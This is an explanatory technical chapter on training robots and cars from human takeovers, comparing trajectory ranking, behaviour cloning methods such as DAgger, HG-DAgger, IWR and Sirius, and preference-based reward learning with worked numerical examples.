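# Learning from human interventions in reinforcement learning: trajectory ranking, behaviour cloning and value propagation compared

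## What a human intervention tells a learning agent

Learning from human interventions is a way of training robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs. A person watches the machine act and takes over when it goes wrong, and a learning algorithm uses the record of those takeovers to change how the machine behaves. The practice belongs to interactive imitation learning, which *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2022) distinguishes from other approaches by the teacher's involvement while the system learns. In older imitation learning, the teacher only records demonstrations beforehand. Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, only a numerical score that the machine tries to raise by trial and error. Intervention methods use techniques from both older imitation learning and reinforcement learning.

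An *intervention*, or *takeover*, is a stretch of one or more steps in which a person replaces a running machine's actions with their own. The *correction* is the action or short run of actions the person performs during that stretch.

### States, actions and values

The machine, or *agent*, acts in discrete time steps. At each step $t$ it receives a *state* $s_t$, a list of numbers that describes the situation. In a driving experiment that Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) ran for *HG-DAgger*, the list was

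$$s_t = (y, \theta, v, l_l, l_r, d_l, d_r)$$

that is, the car's distance from the median, its heading and speed, the distances to the two edges of its lane, and the distances to the nearest obstacle ahead in each of two lanes. The *action*, $a_t = (\text{steering angle}, \text{speed})$, was the command that the car then carried out. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action, $a_t = \pi(s_t)$. A crude one might steer left whenever the obstacle in the right lane comes closer than twenty metres; the policies in this literature are mostly neural networks. One attempt at the task is an *episode*, and its states and actions in order, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_T, a_T)$, make up a *trajectory*.

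Reinforcement learning adds a *reward* $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$, a number that scores each step. A robot arm pushing a plug into a socket might get 1 when the plug seats and 0 at every other step. The agent aims for a high total, and most methods multiply a reward by a factor $\gamma$, just below 1, for each step the agent waits for it.

A reward of that kind arrives too late to guide the early steps. The *action value*, or Q-value, fills the gap:

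$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

The action value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. When a car is closing on a parked lorry, braking has a high action value and holding speed has a low one, even though the crash is still three seconds away.

Agents mostly learn these numbers by *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, which corrects an estimate using the estimate for the state that follows:

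$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the arm grasps the plug, lifts it and pushes it in. The push gives a reward of 1, all values start at zero, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The first success raises the value of pushing to 0.5 and leaves the rest at zero. The second raises the value of lifting to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$, and the third raises the value of grasping to about 0.10. Value therefore spreads back one step per attempt. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, gives the example of a commuter driving home who hits a traffic jam and can revise the estimated journey time before arriving.

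The *critic* is the network that estimates action values, and the policy improves by shifting towards actions with high estimates. Many such methods are *off-policy*. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that off-policy methods can learn from actions that somebody else chose, including human demonstrations. A critic needs this property to train on the actions a human takes during a takeover.

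The reward is the weak point of reinforcement learning. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), who turn human takeovers into action values in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, add that trial and error is dangerous on a real road. Both problems are reasons to use a person as the source of the training signal.

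### Copying, and why errors compound

*Behaviour cloning*, the simplest way to learn from a person, trains the policy by supervised learning to reproduce the actions $a^h_t$ recorded while the person did the task.

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \sum_t \ln \pi(a^h_t \mid s_t)$$

The recording covers only the states that the person reached. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the data contain almost no examples of what to do with two wheels on the verge. The cloned policy makes a small error, drifts into a state it has no examples for, and makes a larger error. This difference between the states in training and the states at test time is called *covariate shift*.

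Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard account of the damage. Let $J$ be the total cost of an episode of $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let the clone disagree with the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's own states. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

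The clone can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, and may then incur the full cost on each of up to $T$ remaining steps. With $T = 40$ and a 1% error rate, the bound allows an extra cost of 16 out of a possible 40, and the extra cost is this high in some problems.

Their remedy, *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation), gathers training data where the learner goes:

1. Train a first policy on expert demonstrations.
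2. Let the current policy act, and record the states it visits.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action the expert would have taken.
4. Add the labels to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the best policy $\hat\pi$ in the sequence satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

so the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$. The error $\epsilon_N$ now refers to the states that the learners themselves visited, and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the episode *if the expert acts from the next step on*. The proof hands the episode over to the learner one step at a time and charges at most $u$ for each disagreement. If an expert can undo any slip within about three steps, $u$ is around 3, and the same 40 steps with the same 1% error give 1.2 plus a constant. If one slip sends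 the car off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and DAgger has no advantage in the bound. A human takeover is a physical version of this thought experiment, since it shows how much a competent person could still rescue from the state in which the agent left things.

Ross and colleagues tested the idea on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A policy cloned from a human player did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly all alike and never showed the player recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap of training per round, the policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program stood in for the human expert, the cloned policy kept getting stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from well back, so its demonstrations never included Mario standing right against an obstacle.

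Later theory complicates this contrast. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning's error can also grow only linearly with the length of the task if it trains on the logarithmic loss, uses one policy for all time steps, and copies a deterministic expert. Under those conditions, and without further assumptions about the policies, interactive methods cannot do better in general. But robots and cars have continuous controls, and for that setting Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found that a smooth, deterministic clone of a smooth, deterministic expert can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. The demonstrations can fit two different models of the machine's dynamics, and a policy that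 imitates well under both will destabilise one of them. Where the dynamics may be unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid this exponential growth.

These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues found that error did not grow with task length in a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous controls. Robot engineers can also partly control the problem with *action chunking*, where the policy commits to $k$ actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) describes a setting where the error of a one-step policy can compound as $2^H$ over $H$ steps, while the error of a policy that fits the expert over whole chunks stays within the order of $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For 40 steps and chunks of 8, the factor falls from about a trillion to about 59,000, which is an improvement but still a weak guarantee.

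The choice of method also depends on how one measures the expert's time. Behaviour cloning is hard to beat when the measure is the number of trajectories. When it is the number of labelled states, *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that a variant of DAgger does better, provided that mistakes are easy to recover from. Counting states suits takeovers, because a person who steps in for a few seconds labels only those seconds. So there is still a case for correcting an agent on the states it visits, but it is narrower than the improvement from quadratic to linear error growth suggests. *Physical AI* (2026) also points out that DAgger's bounds assume some policy can achieve a low error on the visited states, and that they do not guarantee good performance from a finite amount of data.

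### Who holds the controls

DAgger requires a kind of labelling that people do badly. In its plainest form, the learner drives throughout while the expert supplies the right steering angle for every state, in effect turning a wheel that is not connected to the car. In a mixed form, the algorithm makes a weighted random choice at each step between carrying out the learner's action and the expert's. Kelly and colleagues argue that this feels to drivers like lag in the steering and makes them overcorrect, much as pilots can set an aircraft oscillating. In their 2018 simulations, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner had control more of the time. They suspected that the quality of the human labels had declined, but did not measure it. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) still lists the constant switching as a practical obstacle.

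Their solution was to let the person hold the switch. Write $a^h_t$ for the human action and $a^\pi_t$ for the action that the policy outputs. The machine executes

$$a_t = g_t\,a^h_t + (1 - g_t)\,a^\pi_t, \qquad g_t \in \{0, 1\}$$

The *gate* $g_t$ is 1 while the person is in control and 0 otherwise. In Kelly and colleagues' test car, the expert took sole control by turning the steering wheel and gave it up by pressing a button.

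Nearly all the methods that follow share this formula, but they differ in what the gate $g$ depends on. Kelly and colleagues make it a function of the state, so the person steps in when the car leaves the set of situations they consider acceptable. Peng and colleagues make it a function of the state and the agent's action, so the person objects to a particular move. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) make it a probability that depends on a stretch of recent history, because the people they recorded tended to step in when progress had stalled. Each version is an assumption about human behaviour, and an algorithm built on the wrong one will interpret its data incorrectly.

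The gate can also take values between 0 and 1. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) execute a weighted average of the person's action and the policy's during a takeover, giving the person more weight when the policy is uncertain, when the two actions point in different directions, or when the person pushes hard. On two real robot tasks, the trained policies' success rates were at least 30 percentage points higher than with an all-or-nothing gate. However, two of the paper's authors supplied those corrections, and the gains were smaller with data from 14 novices. Blending also means that part of each recorded correction comes from the policy being corrected. From here on, $g_t$ is 0 or 1.

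### What a takeover leaves in the log

The formula contains two human contributions, a gate that records when the person would not leave the agent in charge and a correction, $a^h_t$, that records what the person did instead. Teegavarapu and colleagues model the supervisor as this pair, a gating function and a human policy. Either can be wrong when the other is right. A nervous driver may take the wheel too early but then steer well, while a novice with a joystick may spot the mistake at once but correct it badly.

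A gate that stays at 0 is also data, but it is ambiguous. Peng and colleagues take the absence of a takeover as a sign that the agent's behaviour suits the person. It may equally mean that the person was slow, was looking elsewhere, or expected the robot to recover on its own. Kelly and colleagues in effect acknowledge this problem by restricting their method to settings where the expert can recognise danger quickly and react to it. They also note that the person sees more than the agent does. If a driver takes over to brake for a child behind a hedge, the takeover will look arbitrary to an agent that observes only lane distances.

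The data from an intervention never include the state that the policy's own action would have led to. While the person steers, the software can still compute that action, and some methods store it, but the car never carries it out. As Peng and colleagues observe, this rules out an ordinary TD update for the rejected action, because the update needs a next state. Trying the action afterwards on a real road to see whether it was dangerous is not an option.

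### After the fact, on request, or at will

A person can enter training at several moments. Celemin and colleagues describe them all with a flag at every step for whether the person gave feedback, along with the content of any feedback given.

With feedback *after the episode*, the flag stays at zero until the end. The person then picks the better of two recorded trajectories or scores a single one. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring tool in which the annotator draws a curve between 0 and 1 along a video's timeline to mark progress towards the goal. The person needs no skill at the controls but cannot prevent mistakes during the episode.

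Help *on request*, also called *robot-gated* intervention, means that software watches for trouble and calls the person. ThriftyDAgger, for instance, asks for help when the state looks unfamiliar or when it estimates a low chance of finishing the task, and it works within a budget for human effort. The supervisor can do something else in the meantime, but the software may miss a situation where help is needed.

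With intervention *at will*, also called *human-gated* control, the person watches throughout and decides when to step in. Sirius, which learns from the operators of working robots, and Proxy Value Propagation both use this kind of control.

Peng and colleagues divide this list into two kinds of involvement. It is *passive* when the person ranks or grades behaviour or waits for the agent to ask for help, and *active* when the person can step in on their own judgement while the agent runs. They make this distinction for safety reasons: if a self-driving car decides when to request help, there is no firm limit on the risk to the person inside. Active involvement provides that limit but requires unbroken attention, which Wan and colleagues consider its main drawback.

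### One episode of 40 steps

In a hypothetical example, a robot arm has to put a can into a cupboard while a person supervises with a hand controller and can take over at any time.

| Steps | In control | What happens | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | Robot | Grasps the can, lifts it and carries it towards the cupboard | 0 |
| 16–25 | Robot | Veers off course and ends up pressing the can against the door | 0 |
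| 26–33 | Person | Backs the arm away and lines it up with the opening | 1 |
| 34–40 | Robot | Places the can on the shelf and lets go | 0 |

The log contains 40 states, 40 executed actions and two changes of control. Eight of the actions are corrections. If the person had acted as DAgger's expert, they would have provided 40 labels, one for each state. If they had instead watched a recording and compared it with another attempt, they would have given a single judgement of the whole episode.

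The robot makes its first mistake at step 16, but the log doesn't mark it. The person takes over ten steps later, a *reaction delay* of two seconds if the arm receives five commands a second, as the racing kart did. The switch at step 26 is the algorithm's only evidence that something went wrong. The gate value is 0 for both the earlier good actions and the later ones that caused the trouble, so it doesn't show where the trouble began. The methods differ in how they value steps 16 to 25.

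## Ranking trajectories after the agent has acted

The simplest way to deal with steps 16 to 25 is to judge each attempt as a whole. The person lets the arm finish, watches recordings of two attempts and picks the better one. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* turns many such choices into a reward function and trains the agent on it. The person never has to touch the controls, but each choice carries very little information.

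### From choices to a reward function

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the system that most later work starts from. It runs three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the total *predicted* reward.
2. The software cuts pairs of short clips from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
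3. A neural network called the *reward model*, $\hat r(s,a)$, trains on all the choices so far, so that the clips people preferred come out with higher totals.

The third process needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted rewards summed over clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, then

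$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_t \hat r(s^i_t, a^i_t)$$

and when the person picks $\sigma^1$, the loss is $-\ln P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)$.

Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 5 in the first clip and 3 in the second. The model then predicts that the person will pick the first clip with probability $e^5/(e^5+e^3) \approx 0.88$. If the person picks it, the loss is $-\ln 0.88 \approx 0.13$ and training changes little. If the person picks the other clip, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is much larger. Only the gap between the totals matters, as with Elo ratings in chess, so totals of 105 and 103 would give the same result.

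People occasionally err even when the answer is obvious, but the formula implies that they almost never do when the gap is wide. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which lowers the 0.88 to 0.84. They also trained several reward models on different samples of the choices, and asked the person about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, choosing pairs this way made the results worse.

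### The experiments of 2017

Contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm did most of the judging. They watched clips of one to two seconds and typically answered in three to five seconds. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human choices per task produced agents nearly as good as agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 choices each, were more mixed. The agent learned a good deal in most of them but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same learning algorithm trained on the game's own score, because the labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each human-feedback result comes from a single training run, and one of the authors did the labelling for two of the robot tasks.

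A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human choices, made in under an hour. People can easily judge which of two attempts looks more like a backflip, even though a reward for one seems hard to write down.

The person has to keep judging clips throughout training, because as the policy changes, the agent reaches situations that the early clips never showed. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the judgements at the start, using simulated labels, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

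### Doing better than the demonstrations

A cloned policy rarely does much better than its demonstrator, but a ranking of several demonstrations can indicate how to improve on them. If higher-ranked attempts at a lap get further around the track, a reward model fitted to the ranking will tend to give more reward for greater distance. Reinforcement learning can then produce a policy that gets further than any of the demonstrations.

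In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, an algorithm that trains a reward model by applying the Bradley-Terry loss to a fixed set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The training that follows needs no human supervision. For most of their Atari games, they cut 6,000 pairs of clips from 12 recorded demonstrations and gave each clip the rank of its demonstration. The clip from the better demonstration never started earlier than the clip from the worse one, which encouraged the model to give higher rewards to later stages of play.

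The demonstrators were partly trained agents, and the true scores supplied the ranking. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. Four of the eight show the range:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

The Q\*bert score makes the method look better than it is. The learned reward tracked the true score poorly in that game, and the agent had found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that appears in none of the demonstrations. In Hero, the learned reward was useless.

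Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to rank the same recordings. They labelled each pair with the most common of six answers, but the labels agreed with the true scores for only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, it performed well with up to about 15% of the pairs ranked wrongly.

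Later work showed that such models can learn the wrong reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied these failures systematically and found that irrelevant features, noisy choices and an incomplete view of the state all made them more likely. An agent that optimised such a reward moved into situations unlike those in the training data, where its predicted reward was high but its true reward was low.

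### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

Summing rewards over a clip assumes that people judge the clip by what the agent achieved in it. Suppose the robot arm gets a reward of 1 when the can is on the shelf and 0 otherwise. Two clips that end before the can arrives both total 0, so the formula predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. But if one arm is moving towards the cupboard and the other is moving away from it, hardly anyone would be indifferent between the clips.

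*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed that people judge *regret* instead, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available:

$$\text{regret}_t = V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $Q^*$ is the action value under the best possible policy and $V^*(s_t)$ is the value of following that policy from $s_t$. The negative of regret is the *advantage*, $A^*$. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), regret describes real people's choices better than summed reward does. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the two models make the same predictions when both recordings start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. The choice of model therefore matters most for short clips, and much less for two complete attempts at putting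 away a can.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, used the regret model to get rid of the reward model. They worked in a common variant of reinforcement learning that gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied. In that variant, the best policy and its advantages carry the same information:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss that contains only the policy:

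$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \frac{e^{S^+}}{e^{S^+} + e^{S^-}}, \qquad S^\pm = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \ln \pi(a^\pm_t \mid s^\pm_t)$$

The plus sign marks the preferred clip. For example, if two one-step clips start in the same state, $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, and the policy gives the preferred action a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.2, then the predicted preference is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$ and the loss is 0.29. Training shifts probability towards the preferred action. The method uses no critic or TD updates. Hejna and colleagues show that Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models, is the special case in which both clips are one step long and start in the same state.

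Contrastive Preference Learning beat earlier methods on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks when it worked from the numerical state. When it worked from images, it trained 1.6 times as fast as a rival that fits a reward model first. A program generated the preferences for these tasks from estimated regret, so they matched the method's assumption that preferences reflect regret. Results were mixed when the method learned from 100 or 500 choices by real people on simulated walking and hopping robots. It scored 109 against the rival's 89 on one hopping dataset, but 48 against 72 on one walking dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the single person who labelled the walking data had followed a fixed rule.

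Doing without a reward model has not since become the obvious choice. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested Inverse Preference Learning, a related method that also skips the reward model, in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. With 100 choices, it opened a drawer in 51% of attempts, compared with 92% for an agent trained with a plain reward model.

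### One label for forty steps

Suppose the person compares the 40-step can episode with another in which the arm drops the can, and prefers the first. For every step $t$ of the preferred episode,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat r_t} = -(1 - P)$$

With $P = 0.88$, each of the 40 predicted rewards gets the same upward push of 0.12, including those for the ten steps in which the arm veered off and pressed the can against the door. The reward model can learn that those steps were bad only if similar steps appear in trajectories that lose other comparisons. This is the *credit assignment problem*, which Celemin and colleagues describe as the drawback of asking so little of the teacher.

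Gao and colleagues studied a standard reward model on a task where an arm has to close a box. The predicted rewards were almost flat within each clip, although the true reward varied a good deal. They attribute this to the loss, which only requires the preferred clip to have the higher total, whichever steps the difference comes from. Their remedy adds a single expert demonstration and weights each step by how closely it resembles something the expert did. With 100 choices, this raised success at closing the box from 2% to 47%. On a handle-pulling task, however, a rival method that ranks whole lists of clips reached 61%, against 53% for theirs. The weighting can also hide mistakes. A step with the can jammed against the door resembles nothing in a good demonstration, so it gets a low weight and the model learns little about the mistake from the comparison.

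An experiment on a real robot gave similar evidence. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained an arm to peel fruit and vegetables, then refined it using an expert's scores on a scale rather than choices between pairs. The expert rated the peel's thickness for every half-second of each recording and the look of the whole peel once. Refinement raised success from three to five out of five apples, and from four to five out of five potatoes. When Lin and colleagues instead spread one reward over each whole recording, the arm succeeded on two apples and no potatoes, fewer than before refinement. Five trials per condition is very few, and they warn against reading much into small differences, but a fall from four potatoes to none is hard to attribute to chance alone.

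*TraCeS* (2025) learns from labels that mark whether a trajectory has broken a safety constraint. A single label at the end of each episode generally produced weaker policies than labels at several checkpoints, but it still worked on several tasks.

A single overall verdict also combines different reasons for preferring one attempt to another. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had a robot move toast to a plate with a spatula. One attempt might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. People find it hard to say which is better overall, so their answers are noisy. The researchers therefore let annotators name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and choose the better attempt on each. In a table-setting task, the reward learned this way rose around when the robot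 placed each item, whereas the reward learned from overall verdicts jumped near the end of the episode, when the robot had completed nothing important.

Across four real tasks, the method did 38 percentage points better than the next best. The gap was smaller in a simulated task of putting objects in the right containers, where the method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 73% to 79% for ordinary overall preferences and 4% for behaviour cloning. Most of the improvement over behaviour cloning in that task came from plain ranking.

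### What ranking asks of the person

Ranking assumes little about the person's timing, because they judge behaviour that has already finished. It makes no difference whether they would have noticed the mistake at step 16 or step 26. Peng and colleagues, who favour takeovers, concede that ranking suits tasks that people cannot perform. Their example is a simulated six-legged robot that needs an exact torque at every joint. A person can see whether the robot is walking, even though they could not supply those torques by hand.

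Ordinary people also seem to judge trajectories well enough. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared human choices with those of a program on seven simulated control datasets, four of which used labels from people outside robotics. The average score was 78.6 with the program's labels and 75.5 with human labels, though on one walking dataset the drop was larger, from 108 to 91. In *OPRIDE* (2026), 15 people who had played video games before made 50 comparisons each per Atari task, and the method still outperformed the others despite the noise in their answers.

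The serious objection to this method is safety, because nobody steps in to prevent a crash. Christiano and colleagues drew their first clips from an untrained policy moving at random, and removed the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls over. This does no harm in a simulator, but it would be dangerous on a real road, which is the objection Peng and colleagues make to all passive involvement.

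Researchers can show people simulated behaviour instead. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) did this in a study with ten comparisons per task, because running arbitrary trajectories on the real robot would have been unsafe. The alternative was a safety filter on the real robot, but it would have allowed only acceptable behaviour, leaving people no bad examples to reject. Simulation requires a simulator good enough for people to judge the behaviour.

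Labelling also takes time. Christiano and colleagues kept their clips short because longer ones, though more informative per clip, were less informative per frame. At five commands a second, a pair of 40-step episodes takes 16 seconds to watch, so watching 700 pairs would take about three hours, not counting the time spent deciding between them. Torne and colleagues collected 295 pairs for the toast task alone. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, add that the labels are subjective and noisy, and that the agent often needs a great deal of practice to reach a good policy. They avoid a separate labelling session by making their preference pairs from takeovers.

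Peng and colleagues also object that, when a person can do the task, ranking makes little use of what that person could have shown the agent while it was running. In the can episode, that demonstration would be the eight steps that got the arm away from the door.

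## Copying the human's corrections: HG-DAgger, Intervention Weighted Regression and Sirius

Behaviour cloning is the obvious way to use the corrections in a takeover. HG-DAgger clones the person's steps and ignores the robot's. Intervention Weighted Regression clones both but gives more weight to the person's, and Sirius also removes the robot's steps just before each takeover.

### Cloning only the person's steps

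HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, starts from a policy cloned from ordinary demonstrations. The policy then acts under supervision, and the software stores a state and an action only while the person is in control:

$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(s_t, a^h_t) : g_t = 1\}$$

After each round $i$, HG-DAgger adds the new pairs to all the earlier data and retrains the policy. It keeps steps 26 to 33 of the can episode and discards the other 32, so it doesn't require identifying when the robot's mistake began. It relies on the person to step in while the situation can still be rescued, and then to steer well. Kelly and colleagues expected good steering because the person has uninterrupted control, as in an ordinary demonstration.

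In 2018, Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car weaving between parked cars on a two-lane road. Behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all began with the same 10,000 human-labelled steps and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. On a real car driving among simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The real-car test covered only five obstacle layouts, and Kelly and colleagues treat it as a reason for further trials rather than as proof.

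HG-DAgger also used the takeovers to estimate danger. The policy was a group of neural networks, and the spread of their outputs measured its "doubt" in each state. Kelly and colleagues averaged the doubt at the last quarter of the takeovers and used the result as a threshold. Simulated cars that started in states with doubt above the threshold collided about 12 times as often per metre as cars that started below it. The timing of a takeover therefore carries information, but HG-DAgger's cloning step does not use it.

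### Why the robot's own steps matter

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, argued that discarding the robot's steps causes problems in precise tasks. Retraining on corrections alone can change the policy's behaviour everywhere, including where it used to succeed. The arm might learn to back away from the door but start approaching the cupboard at a new angle, and fail in a way that no correction covers. Many steering angles keep a car in its lane, but threading a rod through a ring leaves very little room for error. Mandlekar and colleagues call the places that need this precision *bottlenecks*, and they expect people to take over near the entrance to a bottleneck and return control once the robot is through.

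Their derivation treats the person as the editor of a dataset. By choosing when to take over, the person settles on a distribution of trajectories $q$ that solves

$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}[\ln R(\tau)] - \mathrm{KL}\left[q \,\|\, p_\pi\right]$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory and $p_\pi$ is the distribution of trajectories that the current policy produces. The KL term measures how far apart the two distributions are. The person wants successful episodes in the dataset, but also ones that stay close to what the robot already does. The policy then clones the edited dataset, and the process repeats. HG-DAgger keeps none of the robot's steps, so in effect it ignores the second term.

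The derivation supports keeping the robot's steps but doesn't say how much they should count. Mandlekar and colleagues settled on equal shares because that worked well across their datasets. Their algorithm, *Intervention Weighted Regression* (IWR), draws half of each training batch from the human steps $\mathcal{D}_I$ and half from the robot steps $\mathcal{D}_R$:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_I}\|\pi(s) - a\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_R}\|\pi(s) - a\|^2$$

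If the can episode were the whole dataset, each of the 8 human steps would count as much as four of the 32 robot steps. Training on the robot's steps mostly teaches the policy to do what it already does, which keeps it from drifting while it learns the corrections.

The experiments used a simulated arm that people steered over the internet by moving a smartphone. In one task the arm threaded a rod through a ring, and in the other it put a pod into a coffee machine and closed the lid. Each operator recorded 30 demonstrations and then supervised three rounds. A round ended when the number of new human steps reached about a third of the number in the original demonstrations. For comparison, operators also recorded a similar amount of new data as full demonstrations.

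| Training data and method | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Further full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Robot and human steps, no reweighting | 74.7% | not tested |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

In the threading task, keeping the robot's steps gave a better final result than discarding them only when the steps were reweighted. The weighting also mattered more than which method's policies were used to collect the data. IWR still reached 87.3% and 85.6% when trained on the dataset gathered with HG-DAgger's policies. All these figures come from the best saved version of each policy, which overstates every method's performance. One operator supplied the threading data and three supplied the coffee data.

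### Sirius sorts the steps into four classes

IWR has an obvious flaw. The arm's mistake in steps 16 to 25 goes into the training data as something to imitate. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, addressed this with Sirius, a system for robots that keep working while they learn. It gives every recorded step one of four labels:

- *demonstration*, if the person recorded it before the robot started work;
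- *intervention*, if the person performed it during a takeover;
- *pre-intervention*, if the robot performed it just before a takeover;
- *robot*, for everything else the robot did.

The designer then chooses what share of the training each class should have. If $P(c)$ is the actual share of class $c$ in the data and $P^*(c)$ is the target share, every step in that class gets the weight

$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

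and the policy minimises the weighted cloning loss over batches of $b$ steps:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} w(c_i) \ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Liu and colleagues set the target for interventions to 0.5, a figure they took from IWR, and the target for pre-intervention steps to zero. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and robot steps get the remainder. For a hypothetical dataset, the calculation looks like this:

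| Class | Actual share | Target share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Intervention | 0.08 | 0.50 | 6.25 |
| Robot | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Pre-intervention | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

A single correction therefore counts about 13 times as much as an ordinary robot step. On the same data, IWR would also give corrections a weight of 6.25, but it would treat the other three classes as one, with a weight of 0.54. Demonstrations would then fall from 20% of the training to about 11%. Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid that, because demonstrations are especially useful in the early rounds, when the robot's own behaviour is still poor.

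Sirius still clones most of what the robot does. *MILE* (2025) notes that IWR and Sirius both use the robot's actions as direct supervision whenever nobody intervenes, and differ only in how they weight the data. Both therefore assume that the robot was doing well when it was left alone.

### The two seconds before a takeover

Sirius identifies the pre-intervention steps using an estimate of human reaction time. Liu and colleagues observed that their operator took about two seconds on average to respond to a mistake, or roughly 15 robot actions. Sirius therefore labels the 15 steps before every takeover as pre-intervention and gives them no weight.

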